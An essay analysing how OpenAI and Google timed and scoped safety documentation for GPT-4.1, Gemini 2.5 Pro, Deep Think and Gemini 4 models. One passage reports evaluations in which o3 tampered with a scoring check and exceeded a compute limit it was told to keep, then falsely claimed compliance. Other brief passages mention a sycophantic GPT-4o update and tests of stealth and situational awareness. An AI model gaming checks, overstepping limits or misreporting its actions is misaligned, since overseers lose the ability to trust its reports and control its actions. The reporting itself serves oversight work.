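OpenAI trains its models to prioritize the system message, or system prompt, over anything a user types. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on conflicts between the two, failing to put the system message first in roughly three cases out of ten. This matters to companies that rely on system messages to control their chatbots, and it is consistent with what SplxAI had found three weeks earlier.

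eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) notes that the StrongREJECT score was lower than those of o3 and GPT-4o mini. Neither eWeek nor VentureBeat gives the score for GPT-4o, which is the comparison most customers needed.

### Compared with what?

When OpenAI called GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model", it was comparing it with the best models available, whereas many critics compared it with the model it replaced. OpenAI's launch scores, all in per cent, partly support both views.

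| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot, whole-file format (coding exercises) | 51.6 | 30.7 | not given | 64.6 | 66.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |

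On the whole, OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was not at the frontier. The model was well behind OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, in mathematics and science. It beat them at fixing software, and OpenAI called it "a leading model for coding", but Google and Anthropic had already reported higher scores on SWE-bench Verified, above 60%.

It also did far better than GPT-4o on every test in the table. The table somewhat exaggerates the science gap, because OpenAI says GPT-4o scores about 54% with a better method of extracting its answers. Even so, a developer who switched from GPT-4o got a substantially different model.

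Heidecke's comparison with o3 is useful for judging catastrophic risk, because if a stronger model can't do much to help someone build a weapon, a weaker one probably can't either. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had found that o3 didn't reach the High threshold in any category, so the comparison is a decent reason not to repeat every dangerous-capability test on GPT-4.1. It would have been more convincing if OpenAI had made it at launch and included the evidence, but OpenAI hadn't yet published the o3 results on 14 April.

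But a stronger model's results are a poor guide to how well a weaker one resists misuse. OpenAI reported StrongREJECT scores of 0.97 for o3 and 0.23 for GPT-4.1. The o3 card labels the measure differently from the Hub, so the two figures may not be exactly comparable, but the gap is large. One plausible reason is that GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, and OpenAI says its reasoning models can consider its safety policies before they answer. Customers therefore could not infer from GPT-4.1's lower capability that it would resist misuse as well as o3.

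Comparing a model with its predecessor shows customers what will change when they switch. Jurinčić told CyberScoop that OpenAI's position "makes sense from a consistency standpoint", but that it didn't make sense for a model that OpenAI advertised as a sort of successor to GPT-4o and that many businesses were likely to adopt.

Nearly every update improves on the previous version in some way, so a developer has to decide how much change justifies a safety document. A gain of 21 points on a major coding test would pass almost any reasonable cutoff. But an update with a smaller gain can still have a serious problem, as OpenAI found later that April when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. Abraham and Bucknall propose that changes in behaviour, as well as gains in capability, should trigger disclosure.

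OpenAI could have met both needs with an addendum of a few pages that explained why results from stronger models made some tests unnecessary and compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o on jailbreaks and instruction conflicts. The company evidently had the tests for that comparison, since it published scores from them a month later.

### Does the White House clause help OpenAI?

The phrase "current industry frontier" excludes GPT-4.1 only if it means the frontier on the day of each release, since better models were already available when GPT-4.1 came out. If it means the frontier of July 2023, GPT-4.1 was in scope, because it was clearly more powerful than GPT-4.

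The White House changed the wording when eight more companies signed in September 2023, as Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The new version covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the signing company has produced. It didn't bind OpenAI, and it probably wouldn't have covered GPT-4.1 either, given that model's scores against o1 and o3-mini. Neither version uses the model being replaced as the benchmark.

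If the commitments did apply, the Hub wouldn't have satisfied them. Wang and colleagues divide the promise of public reporting into seven parts, including limitations, appropriate and inappropriate uses, and societal risks. The Hub covered disallowed content, jailbreaks, factual errors and instruction conflicts, but had no section on bias or wider effects. OpenAI came first among the 16 companies in their study, with 83%. However, they collected evidence only up to the end of 2024, so they did not assess the GPT-4.1 release.

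### What the Hub could and couldn't replace

The Hub was better than a card for comparing models on the same test, and OpenAI could add to it between launches. But it had no assessment of dangerous capabilities and no tests like the following ones from the o3 card. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, had access to early versions of o3 and o4-mini over 15 days. When asked to speed up a program, o3 tampered with the scoring instead in 5 of 24 attempts. Apollo Research gave o3 a budget of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500 and, when questioned, falsely claimed to have stayed within the original budget. Without such tests on the Hub, readers couldn't tell whether anyone had looked for similar behaviour in GPT-4.1.

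OpenAI acknowledged these limits. It called the Hub a "snapshot" and told readers to consider the scores alongside its system cards, but GPT-4.1 had none.

Neither cards nor results pages let readers confirm that the model they are using is the one the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine providers in their sample offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which dated version a general name currently pointed to. None published enough information for an outsider to match a model's responses to a particular set of safety results.

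It is unclear how long OpenAI kept updating the Hub periodically, as it had promised. By August 2026, OpenAI's safety page directed readers to a "deployment safety hub", according to a copy recorded by ConductAtlas. OpenAI lists its system cards and addenda on that newer site, where it doesn't mention replacing the Safety Evaluations Hub.

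## Why did Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety documentation come after its release?

OpenAI justified the missing GPT-4.1 card by saying that the model was not at the frontier. Google couldn't have said that about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google DeepMind's technology chief had announced on 25 March, in *Gemini 2.5*, that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" (Kavukcuoglu, 2025).

Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety documentation appears to have come late mainly because Google regarded the early versions as experiments and was saving its full report for the finished product. Some critics suspected instead that Google hadn't finished its tests. The first model card came out three weeks after the model and had no dangerous-capability results. Those results probably came out about five weeks after the model.

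### From March to August 2025

At first only developers and paying subscribers to the Gemini app could use the model. By the end of March Google had opened it to all Gemini users but still called it "experimental", according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in March* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since first public access | Days from general availability |
|---|---|---|---|
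| 25 March | Google releases the "experimental" model | 0 | 84 before |
| 2 April | Google tells reporters that documents are "forthcoming" | 8 | 76 before |
| 16 April | First model card, six pages | 22 | 62 before |
| 28 April | Revised card, probably the first with dangerous-capability results | 34 | 50 before |
| 6 May | Google releases an updated preview | 42 | 42 before |
| 9 May | Card revised again to cover the update, now 17 pages | 45 | 39 before |
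| 17 June | General availability; technical report | 84 | 0 |
| 27 June | Last revision of the card | 94 | 10 after |
| 29 August | British lawmakers' open letter | 157 | 73 after |

Google probably first published the dangerous-capability results on 28 April, in a revision of the model card. The 9 May card includes the results and notes that Google had corrected an earlier chart and table of them, so Google must have published them before then. According to *Open Letter Background Information*, by PauseAI, the activist group behind the lawmakers' letter, Google revised the card on 28 April and mentioned outside testers for the first time.

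Sources also differ on when the technical report was published. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, puts it in late June, months after the full release. But Google dated the report 17 June, and Doshi (2025), in *We’re expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*, linked to it that day while announcing general availability. Nolan evidently treated March as the full release, which Google disputes.

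The first card was 22 days late and the technical report was 84 days late if 25 March counts as the release date. If 17 June does, the card was two months early and the report was on time.

Google documented its updates to Gemini 2.5 Pro faster than the original model, although the public knew least about the model when it first came out. *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025) said Google had released the May version a couple of weeks early so that developers could use it sooner. The revised model card covered that version three days after its release. A third version followed on 5 June, and the technical report covered it 12 days later.

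### Which date counts as the release?

The White House and Seoul commitments set no deadline for reports. Google chose to publish its full report at general availability, and planned one report per model family. According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google differs from its rivals in publishing technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage.

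Google said it released models early to get feedback. According to the technology news site Techsoma, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google was still working out the best way to release these models and learn from users.

Google replaced the model twice in twelve weeks, so a long report on the March version would soon have been out of date. For example, Google reported in the May card that the new version's score had risen from 70.4% to 75.6% on one coding test and fallen from 86.7% to 83.0% on a mathematics competition.

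But the model Google made generally available on 17 June was the same one the public had been using for 12 days. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, told developers that it had "no changes from the 06-05 preview". It could therefore do the same harm before general availability as after. Google did now promise customers a stable product, but that mattered less than it sounds. Doshi mentioned that companies such as Snap had already been using the latest versions in production for weeks, which is hard to call an experiment.

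Google's April card called the March model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In May, Google renamed the same model "Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish it from the newer version. The new label did not mean that the model was less finished than a preview.

A bigger problem with waiting for general availability is that a model may never reach it. Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists no card for it. Some of its dangerous-capability scores appeared as a comparison in the documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by then a stronger model had replaced it.

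Google could also have gotten feedback on the original Gemini 2.5 Pro in March by giving it to trusted testers first. It did this with Deep Think, a mode announced in May 2025 that lets the model consider several hypotheses before it answers. In *Gemini 2.5*, a post from its developer conference, Google said it was taking extra time with Deep Think for frontier safety tests and advice from experts.

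For safety purposes, first public access is the better date, since that is when people can start misusing a model. A sensible compromise would be to publish a short card with the main dangerous-capability results that day, and a long report once the model stops changing. Google published roughly that, but the short card was three weeks late and the dangerous-capability results were probably five weeks late.

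### What the April card left out

In the April card, Google reported the results of five automated tests, all compared with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. The tests covered ordinary safety, such as whether the model broke content rules or sounded preachy when it refused a request. Google reported no results on weapons, cyberattacks, AI research or deception, the four areas of its Frontier Safety Framework.

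Thomas Woodside, who helped found the Secure AI Project, and Peter Wildeford, who helped found the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, were disappointed by how sparse the model card was. The card as it stood on 19 April listed framework tests in a single bullet point, although according to Gülen, the two critics said it didn't mention the framework at all. They may have missed the bullet point, or Google may have added it after publication. Their main complaint holds either way, because the name of a test doesn't show how the model did on it. Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities, "coming soon".

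Wildeford argued that Google had published so little information, so late, that nobody could verify its public safety commitments. Woodside pointed out that Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Google had published no more in the ten months since, and the earlier four-month delay now looked like part of a pattern. He hoped Google would publish results more often and include models it hadn't yet released.

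When the results came out, they showed that the March version had passed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. The model was still short of the critical level, but Google thought that revisions "in the next few months" might reach it, and sped up work on protections. Companies that defend computer networks would have had good reason to want that information in March.

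In biology, the March model gave detailed answers, some of them potentially usable, but didn't consistently help a user through the hardest steps towards a weapon. Google also tested it for skills a model would need to evade human control. It solved 2 of the 5 challenges on stealth and 2 of the 11 on situational awareness, the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances.

Google's technical report of 17 June, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), has a section on the framework, with results in all four areas. Google again found that the model reached no critical level. But the model solved 6 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, which are at the level of an experienced professional, while the March and May versions each solved 4. Google counted a challenge as solved if any one of 30 to 50 attempts succeeded, so a different number of attempts could explain some of the rise.

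Parts of this report describe earlier versions of the model, although waiting for the final version was supposed to allow a more complete account of it. The deception results come from the March version. Outside groups tested the May preview for several weeks, and Google acknowledged that they did not test the generally available version.

| | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May | Technical report of 17 June |
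|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Safety Framework | One bullet point | Own section | Own section |
| Dangerous-capability results | None | March version in all four areas; May version in cyber only | All four areas, mostly up to the June version; deception from the March version |
| Alert threshold passed | Not mentioned | Yes, for cyberattack assistance | Yes, for cyberattack assistance |
| Outside testing | Not mentioned | Mentioned, with no findings | Findings on the May version; testers unnamed |

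Google also changed its ordinary safety tests between documents. In April it reported that the March model broke its rules on image prompts 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May it gave the improvement for the same model as 0.8 points. In June it reported that the final version was 1.8 points worse than Gemini 1.5 Pro, though it said its reviewers had found nothing egregious. Google warned in both later documents that the tests were new. Because the tests changed, readers can't tell from these numbers whether the model itself became more or less safe between March and June.

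### Had Google finished testing?

Google maintained that it had tested the model before releasing it. In the 2 April statement, quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), a spokesperson said that this testing included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Assurance evaluations are tests by Google staff outside the team that built the model. After the April card came out, Google said in another statement that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and that a fuller report would follow with the final version.

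*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quotes Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank. He called the card "meager" and saw in it a "race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". He thought the delay and the missing results suggested that Google hadn't finished its safety testing before the release, and still hadn't by mid-April. Alternatively, he thought Google might have done the tests but now had a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to everyone.

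Google's documents don't settle which was true. The statement of 2 April covered two kinds of testing and didn't mention dangerous-capability tests. But in the April card, Google listed framework tests among the evaluations it said it had carried out "prior to release", which is some evidence against Bankston's first theory. In the May card, Google removed "prior to release" from this passage and moved the framework tests to their own section. This could be ordinary editing, since the card now covered two versions with different release dates.

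Google also wrote in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. This suggests an explanation that Bankston didn't raise. Google's framework allows a release between scheduled rounds of tests to rely on earlier results, so Google could have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before the new results were in without breaking its own rules, unless the improvement counted as an exceptional jump. In the technical report, Google said it ran the full set of tests because the model was markedly better than Gemini 2.0 Pro "across the board".

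None of the three documents gives dates for the dangerous-capability tests. Google could have answered Bankston by adding one line with the dates, which would not have revealed anything useful to an attacker.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected more broadly, telling Fortune that nobody would accept rushing a car or a plane to market and looking into safety afterwards. The comparison is unfair to Google if it finished testing before the release. But for the first three weeks, users of Gemini 2.5 Pro had only Google's word that it had, whereas car buyers don't have to rely on the manufacturer's word about safety.

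Bankston also worried about Google's plan to publish one full report per model family. A version fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity might behave very differently from the original, and he feared that Google would stop publishing separate results for such versions. Google has since published cards for some variants, including one for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which it last updated in October 2025.

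### The lawmakers' letter

The argument continued after the technical report was published. On 29 August a cross-party group of 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind in a letter of breaking its international promises. The letter was organised by PauseAI, whose members had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. TIME, which first reported the letter, named the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron among the signatories. The number of signatories has since risen to 63, according to PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025).

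The lawmakers, relying mainly on the Seoul commitments, called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". In its background notes, PauseAI said that publishing the first safety report almost a month after release violated the "spirit" of Google's promise to assess risks. It also said that Google had "explicitly" violated a separate promise to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in testing.

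PauseAI was right to separate its two charges. A late model card breaks the Seoul commitments only if one reads a deadline into them. The second charge, about disclosing who tested the model, is stronger. In April, Google did not answer reporters who asked whether the British or American government institutes had tested it. Google's technical report described the outside testers only as civil society and commercial organisations, which Google had paid for their time. The Seoul wording doesn't plainly require a company to name each tester, but whether a government was involved is close to the main thing it asks companies to disclose.

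Google replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was meeting its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. Its spokesperson told Nolan that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers check its models, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This directly answered one of the questions asked in April, nearly five months earlier.

The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, which would end the argument about "experimental" releases. They also asked for safety reports on a set timeline for every future release, the names of all government and independent testers, and the exact dates of testing. The dates would take little effort to provide and would be the most useful for judging a case like this one, because a model card published on launch day can still leave readers unsure whether the tests came before the release.

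### OpenAI's deep research

Google's delay followed a similar one at OpenAI, which launched its deep research tool in February 2025 and published the system card weeks later, as Nolan and Kahn pointed out. Bankston saw both delays as failures to make safety reporting keep pace with releases.

OpenAI later cited deep research as a precedent for its promise to publish findings "with each frontier model release". If a card published weeks later counts as "with" the release, the promise allows more delay than its wording suggests. Google's first card came after a similar delay, but once it appeared, Google at least told readers at which stage of the release it would publish the full report.

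### Have Google's later cards been on time?

The dates that Google DeepMind lists for its main Gemini models after the 2.5 series suggest an improvement:

| Model | Date listed for the card |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 December 2025 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21 July 2026 |
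| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 |

The list gives the date on which Google published or last updated each card, but no launch dates. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives only 27 June 2025. Someone relying on the list would conclude that the card was ten days or three months late, depending on how they counted, and would not learn about the April and May versions.

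The list does give the latest date on which each card could have first appeared. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, that date shows that any delay was short. Google announced the Gemini 3.5 models in the week of its annual developer conference, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026), and the card is dated 19 May, in the same week. The other dates follow the order of the version numbers almost perfectly, as they would if Google published each card with its model and didn't change it afterwards. Google therefore probably published most of these cards on release day, but the list can't prove it.

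A model card published on time may also contain less than it used to. Google DeepMind now puts the full results of its dangerous-capability tests in separate safety reports and summarises them in the cards, so the full results can come out late even when the card is on time. The date beside Gemini 3 Pro means Google has not revised that card since 18 November 2025, even though people were arguing three months later about whether Gemini 3 Deep Think needed new documentation.

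## When does an old card cover a new mode or variant?

Developers sometimes publish no new safety results for an update, arguing that it runs on a model they have already tested. Google made this argument in February 2026 about an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which the model uses much more computation on each answer. Old results carry over only if nothing that changed could have affected them. A developer that only adds a new button for a tested model, for example, would learn little by repeating weeks of weapons tests. In the Deep Think case, however, the underlying model had almost certainly changed.

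### What has to stay the same

Whether an old card covers a new mode or variant depends mostly on whether the weights have changed. Further training can change what a model knows and how it behaves, so test results from the old weights are only an estimate for the new ones.

New tools can change what a model can do even when its weights stay the same. A model that could only describe a cyberattack in one product might be able to carry it out in another that lets it run code. Extra computation can also improve results. If testers gave the model one attempt at each problem and the new mode makes dozens in parallel and picks the best, the old scores may be too low for the new mode.

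A change in safeguards affects only some test results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) says that Google tested for dangerous capabilities without the protections it added for launch. Results like those would still apply if the filters changed, but jailbreak results wouldn't, because they measure the protections themselves.

The old model's distance from a dangerous level also matters. Google calls the gap between its alert threshold and the critical level a "safety buffer". Suppose the critical level is a score of 100 and the alert threshold is 70. If a model scores 60, and no model gains more than 30 points before the next round of tests, everything Google releases in the meantime will stay below 100. If the model scores 80, the same gain could take its successor to 110, so Google has to test again.

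OpenAI's exception for biology, when it reused the ordinary model's results for GPT-5's Pro mode, followed similar logic.

### The Deep Think that got its own card

By contrast, Google published a separate card for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025, and said it had run a full set of dangerous-capability tests because of "exceptional differences" from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, compared with 21.6% for 2.5 Pro. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, it scored 60.7%, compared with 31.6% for 2.5 Pro.

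Google had also trained the model further, using new reinforcement-learning techniques and a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, so this was more than the same model thinking for longer.

Google's tests showed that the model had enough knowledge of some biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear scenarios to reach the early alert threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached. Google couldn't yet tell whether the model had reached the critical level, so it added protections as a precaution.

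Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges on a cybersecurity skills test, while the final version of 2.5 Pro had solved 6. The number of attempts may have differed, so this isn't good evidence of a decline. But someone who assumed that Deep Think was simply a stronger 2.5 Pro would have expected gains everywhere, and could not have known that the worrying gain was in weapons knowledge.

### The update of 12 February 2026

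The updated Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar patterns, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google offered the update to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan and gave selected researchers, engineers and companies access through its API.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), a technical document for the update, explains how Google chose 222 programming problems, how many times it ran each olympiad, and why it left out some competitors' scores. It contains no safety results. Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, asked on X whether he had missed a system card. He thought companies that publish nothing shouldn't get "a free pass" while those that disclose risks face scrutiny.

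Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked Google about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the existing ones applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations that confirm that the model was safe to launch".

Both statements could be true, since a company can run extra tests that it considers unnecessary. Anyone could check the first by reading Google's published results for Gemini 3 Pro, but people had to take the second on trust because Google hadn't released the results behind it.

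Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its initial statement. By his account, Google said that the rise in capability did not trigger any requirement under its Frontier Safety Framework, but that it had run additional tests anyway and would share them shortly. Mowshowitz welcomed the testing but called both the delay and the claim that the testing wasn't required "unacceptable".

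The claim is hard to reconcile with the framework, in which Google promised to evaluate updates that bring a "material increase in performance". A developer has to run those evaluations to find out whether danger has risen, though Google could reasonably have argued that a higher score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of harmless puzzles, needn't mean that it has.

### Which model was Deep Think running on?

A week later, on 19 February, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card. The Midas Project inferred that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model all along. If so, users had used a frontier model for seven days before Google announced it, while Google pointed to tests of the previous model.

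Google's statements strongly support the inference. Its launch post, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, mentioned the previous week's Deep Think update and called 3.1 Pro "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible". A later Google DeepMind product page, *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, describes the mode as "built on top of Gemini 3.1 Pro" and lists the February score of 84.6% under the 3.1 name. Google had originally published that score under the name "Gemini 3 Deep Think".

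It is still an inference that subscribers were using exactly the same weights on 12 February as Google released on 19 February. Gallagher probably goes too far in suggesting "an entirely new model". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states that 3.1 Pro is "based on Gemini 3 Pro" and refers readers to the older card for its architecture and training data. This might explain the spokesperson's first answer, since someone could loosely describe a retrained Gemini 3 Pro as Gemini 3 Pro. The argument still fails, because retraining makes old test results unreliable.

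The ARC-AGI-2 scores give a rough idea of how much came from the newer model and how much from the mode. Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* includes a score of 45.1% for an earlier preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which presumably ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The preview cost about 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro in its ordinary mode.

| ARC-AGI-2 score, % | Ordinary mode | Deep Think | Gain from Deep Think |
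|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1 | 45.1 (preview) | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 84.6 | 7.5 |
| Gain from the newer model | 46.0 | 39.5 | |

Most of the jump from 31.1% to 84.6% came from the newer model. Critics who compared those two scores were combining the effects of the new model and of the mode's extra computation, and 45.1% is the fairer starting point for existing Deep Think subscribers. But separating the two effects makes Google look worse than the headline comparison does. Google would have had a respectable case for relying on its earlier tests if the mode had only used more computation on unchanged weights, but the extra computation accounted for the smaller part of the jump.

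### Were the old results still accurate?

In the 3.1 Pro card, Google reports that it ran a full evaluation under the framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode", and found that the model reached no critical level. So by Google's own tests the update was safe enough to release, even though the first reason Google gave was wrong.

Some of the earlier results still held for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On automated tests of ordinary harmful content, its scores were within about a third of a percentage point of Gemini 3 Pro's. It was also no better at changing people's beliefs, according to Google's measure of manipulation.

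Other results were out of date:

- In cybersecurity, Google found an increase in capability over Gemini 3 Pro, which had already passed the alert threshold. The safety buffer therefore couldn't cover this area, and Google did extra testing.
- On a test of AI research skills, the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27, on a scale adjusted to human performance. In one task, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution took 94.
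- On situational awareness, it succeeded almost every time on three challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. It was inconsistent on the others, so Google judged that it was below the alert threshold.

In cybersecurity, the area where Google was closest to a critical level, 3.1 Pro's new weights added some capability, but Deep Think added no measurable capability, even though it had produced the impressive benchmark scores. Once Google took the cost of computation into account, 3.1 Pro did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with a lot of computation, Deep Think showed no sign of greater capability.

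These are probably the additional tests Google had promised to share. But Google doesn't date them in the card, so readers can't tell whether it finished them before 12 February. The same omission had prolonged the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro the year before.

The results are also brief. For more detail, Google refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, three months before 3.1 Pro came out. After Google DeepMind updated its framework in April 2026, its frontier safety page still listed a full safety report for Gemini 3 Pro but none for 3.1 Pro. Mowshowitz thought the short summary was "way better than nothing" but set a very poor precedent for a model that might be the best in the world.

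Google deserves some credit for dating the 3.1 Pro card the same day it released the model as a preview. Users of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro waited three weeks for a card.

Deep Think users would still have had trouble finding the mode's results. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's list of model cards had an entry for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think but none for Gemini 3 Deep Think. A subscriber would have had to know that the mode ran on 3.1 Pro and look in that model's card. Google could fix this by adding one line to the list.

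Google has written separate cards for small changes to its cheaper models. It published or last updated its cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash within about six weeks in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes that model as based on 3.7 Flash. Google seems to publish cards more reliably for new version numbers than for large gains in capability under an old name, though it hasn't stated such a rule.

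### What if only the computation had changed?

Before the connection with 3.1 Pro became clear, some people defended Google because they assumed Deep Think was the old model with more computation. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in posts quoted by Mowshowitz that critics were missing the point. He said that anyone willing to spend enough could already build a scaffold (software that runs a model many times and combines the results) and get far more out of existing models than Deep Think offered.

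Brown concluded that developers should account for this when they first test a model, for example by asking how well it does with $1,000 of computation and a really good scaffold. If that were normal practice, releasing Deep Think probably wouldn't have changed the risk much compared with Gemini 3 Pro. In a later conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed replacing single scores with curves that show how performance rises with computation, and updating safety frameworks to match.

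Publishing scores at several levels of computation would give developers a much better basis for relying on old results. Suppose a card shows a model's cyber scores with $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 of computation per task. A new mode that uses $50 per task falls within that range, so readers can estimate its risk from those scores. A mode that uses $5,000 falls outside the range and needs new tests. If the card gives only one score, nobody outside the company can tell which case applies.

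Mowshowitz mostly agreed about the testing but not about the release. Mowshowitz argued that if outsiders could already build an equally good scaffold, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with one at its launch. If Google's scaffold was appreciably better, it needed its own tests. Mowshowitz also pointed out that much of the difficulty in using more computation is working out how, so once a company has solved that problem and sells the result, an attacker needs only the money to buy it.

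I think that's true of most misuse, because few people who want to cause harm are also skilled at building scaffolds. Brown's proposal would still be a large improvement, but the developer would have to test with a scaffold at least as good as the one it later sells.

### Gemini 4: a card for Argon

Google released the first Gemini 4 models in stages, starting with the cybersecurity experts it most wanted to help. On 30 September 2026, it gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of partners in its Fairwind Program, which offers approved defenders early access. The announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), described Argon as a frontier model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for reviewing models before release.

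| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Argon goes to selected cybersecurity partners |
| 13 October | Google opens Argon more widely; date on Argon's model card |
| 28 October | Carbon goes to selected cybersecurity defenders |
| 10 November | Google opens Carbon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers |
| 18 November | Google introduces Neon |
| 23 November | Google's list of model cards has an entry for Argon, but not for Carbon, Hydrogen or Neon |

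On the day of Argon's wider release, Google published a post on its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, runs to more than 90 pages, with sections on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control, outside testing and resistance to jailbreaks. Another section covers the Fairwind Program, so Google documented the limited release too, though apparently after it had begun.

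Carbon followed two weeks after Argon's wider release. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it Google's "strongest model" and emphasised cybersecurity and long tasks. Franzen (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, reported that Carbon scored 59 on an independent index of general ability, compared with 50 for Argon. Franzen also noted that Carbon made up facts more often than Argon on one test, and that Google had not yet released a technical report. Google opened the model to the public 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

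Argon's card probably doesn't cover Carbon. Google's list dates the card 13 October, 15 days before Google announced Carbon, and the safety report's contents page lists only Argon. Google could have added Carbon to the card without changing the date, but nothing suggests that it did.

Someone who checked the list, the obvious place to look, on 23 November wouldn't have found a card for Carbon, nearly two weeks after the public got access. Google may still have published safety results in a separate report or linked to them from a launch post. The list may also have been out of date, since its most recent entry was from 5 November, before Carbon's wide release.

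If Google was relying on Argon's results, it had weak grounds for doing so. Google advertised Carbon's gains in cybersecurity, where earlier Gemini models had already passed the alert threshold. A nine-point rise on a general index doesn't show how much more dangerous a model is, but together with Google's own description, it is a good reason to rerun the cyber tests and publish the results.

Neon is a harder case. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as offering frontier-level intelligence at a lower cost. If Neon is weaker than Carbon in every dangerous area, Carbon's results could set an upper limit on Neon's capabilities, but Google would need to publish those results and explain why the limit applies. The results also wouldn't show how well Neon resists jailbreaks, since resistance can vary widely between models from the same developer, as OpenAI's scores for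 o3 and GPT-4.1 illustrate. The same applies to Hydrogen, the other Gemini 4 model missing from the list.

### Should a limited release start the clock?

Google gave selected defenders access to Argon and Carbon 13 days before opening each more widely. Its documents for Argon and Carbon were due on 30 September and 28 October if a developer's duty to publish begins with the first outside user, or on 13 October and 10 November if it begins with public access.

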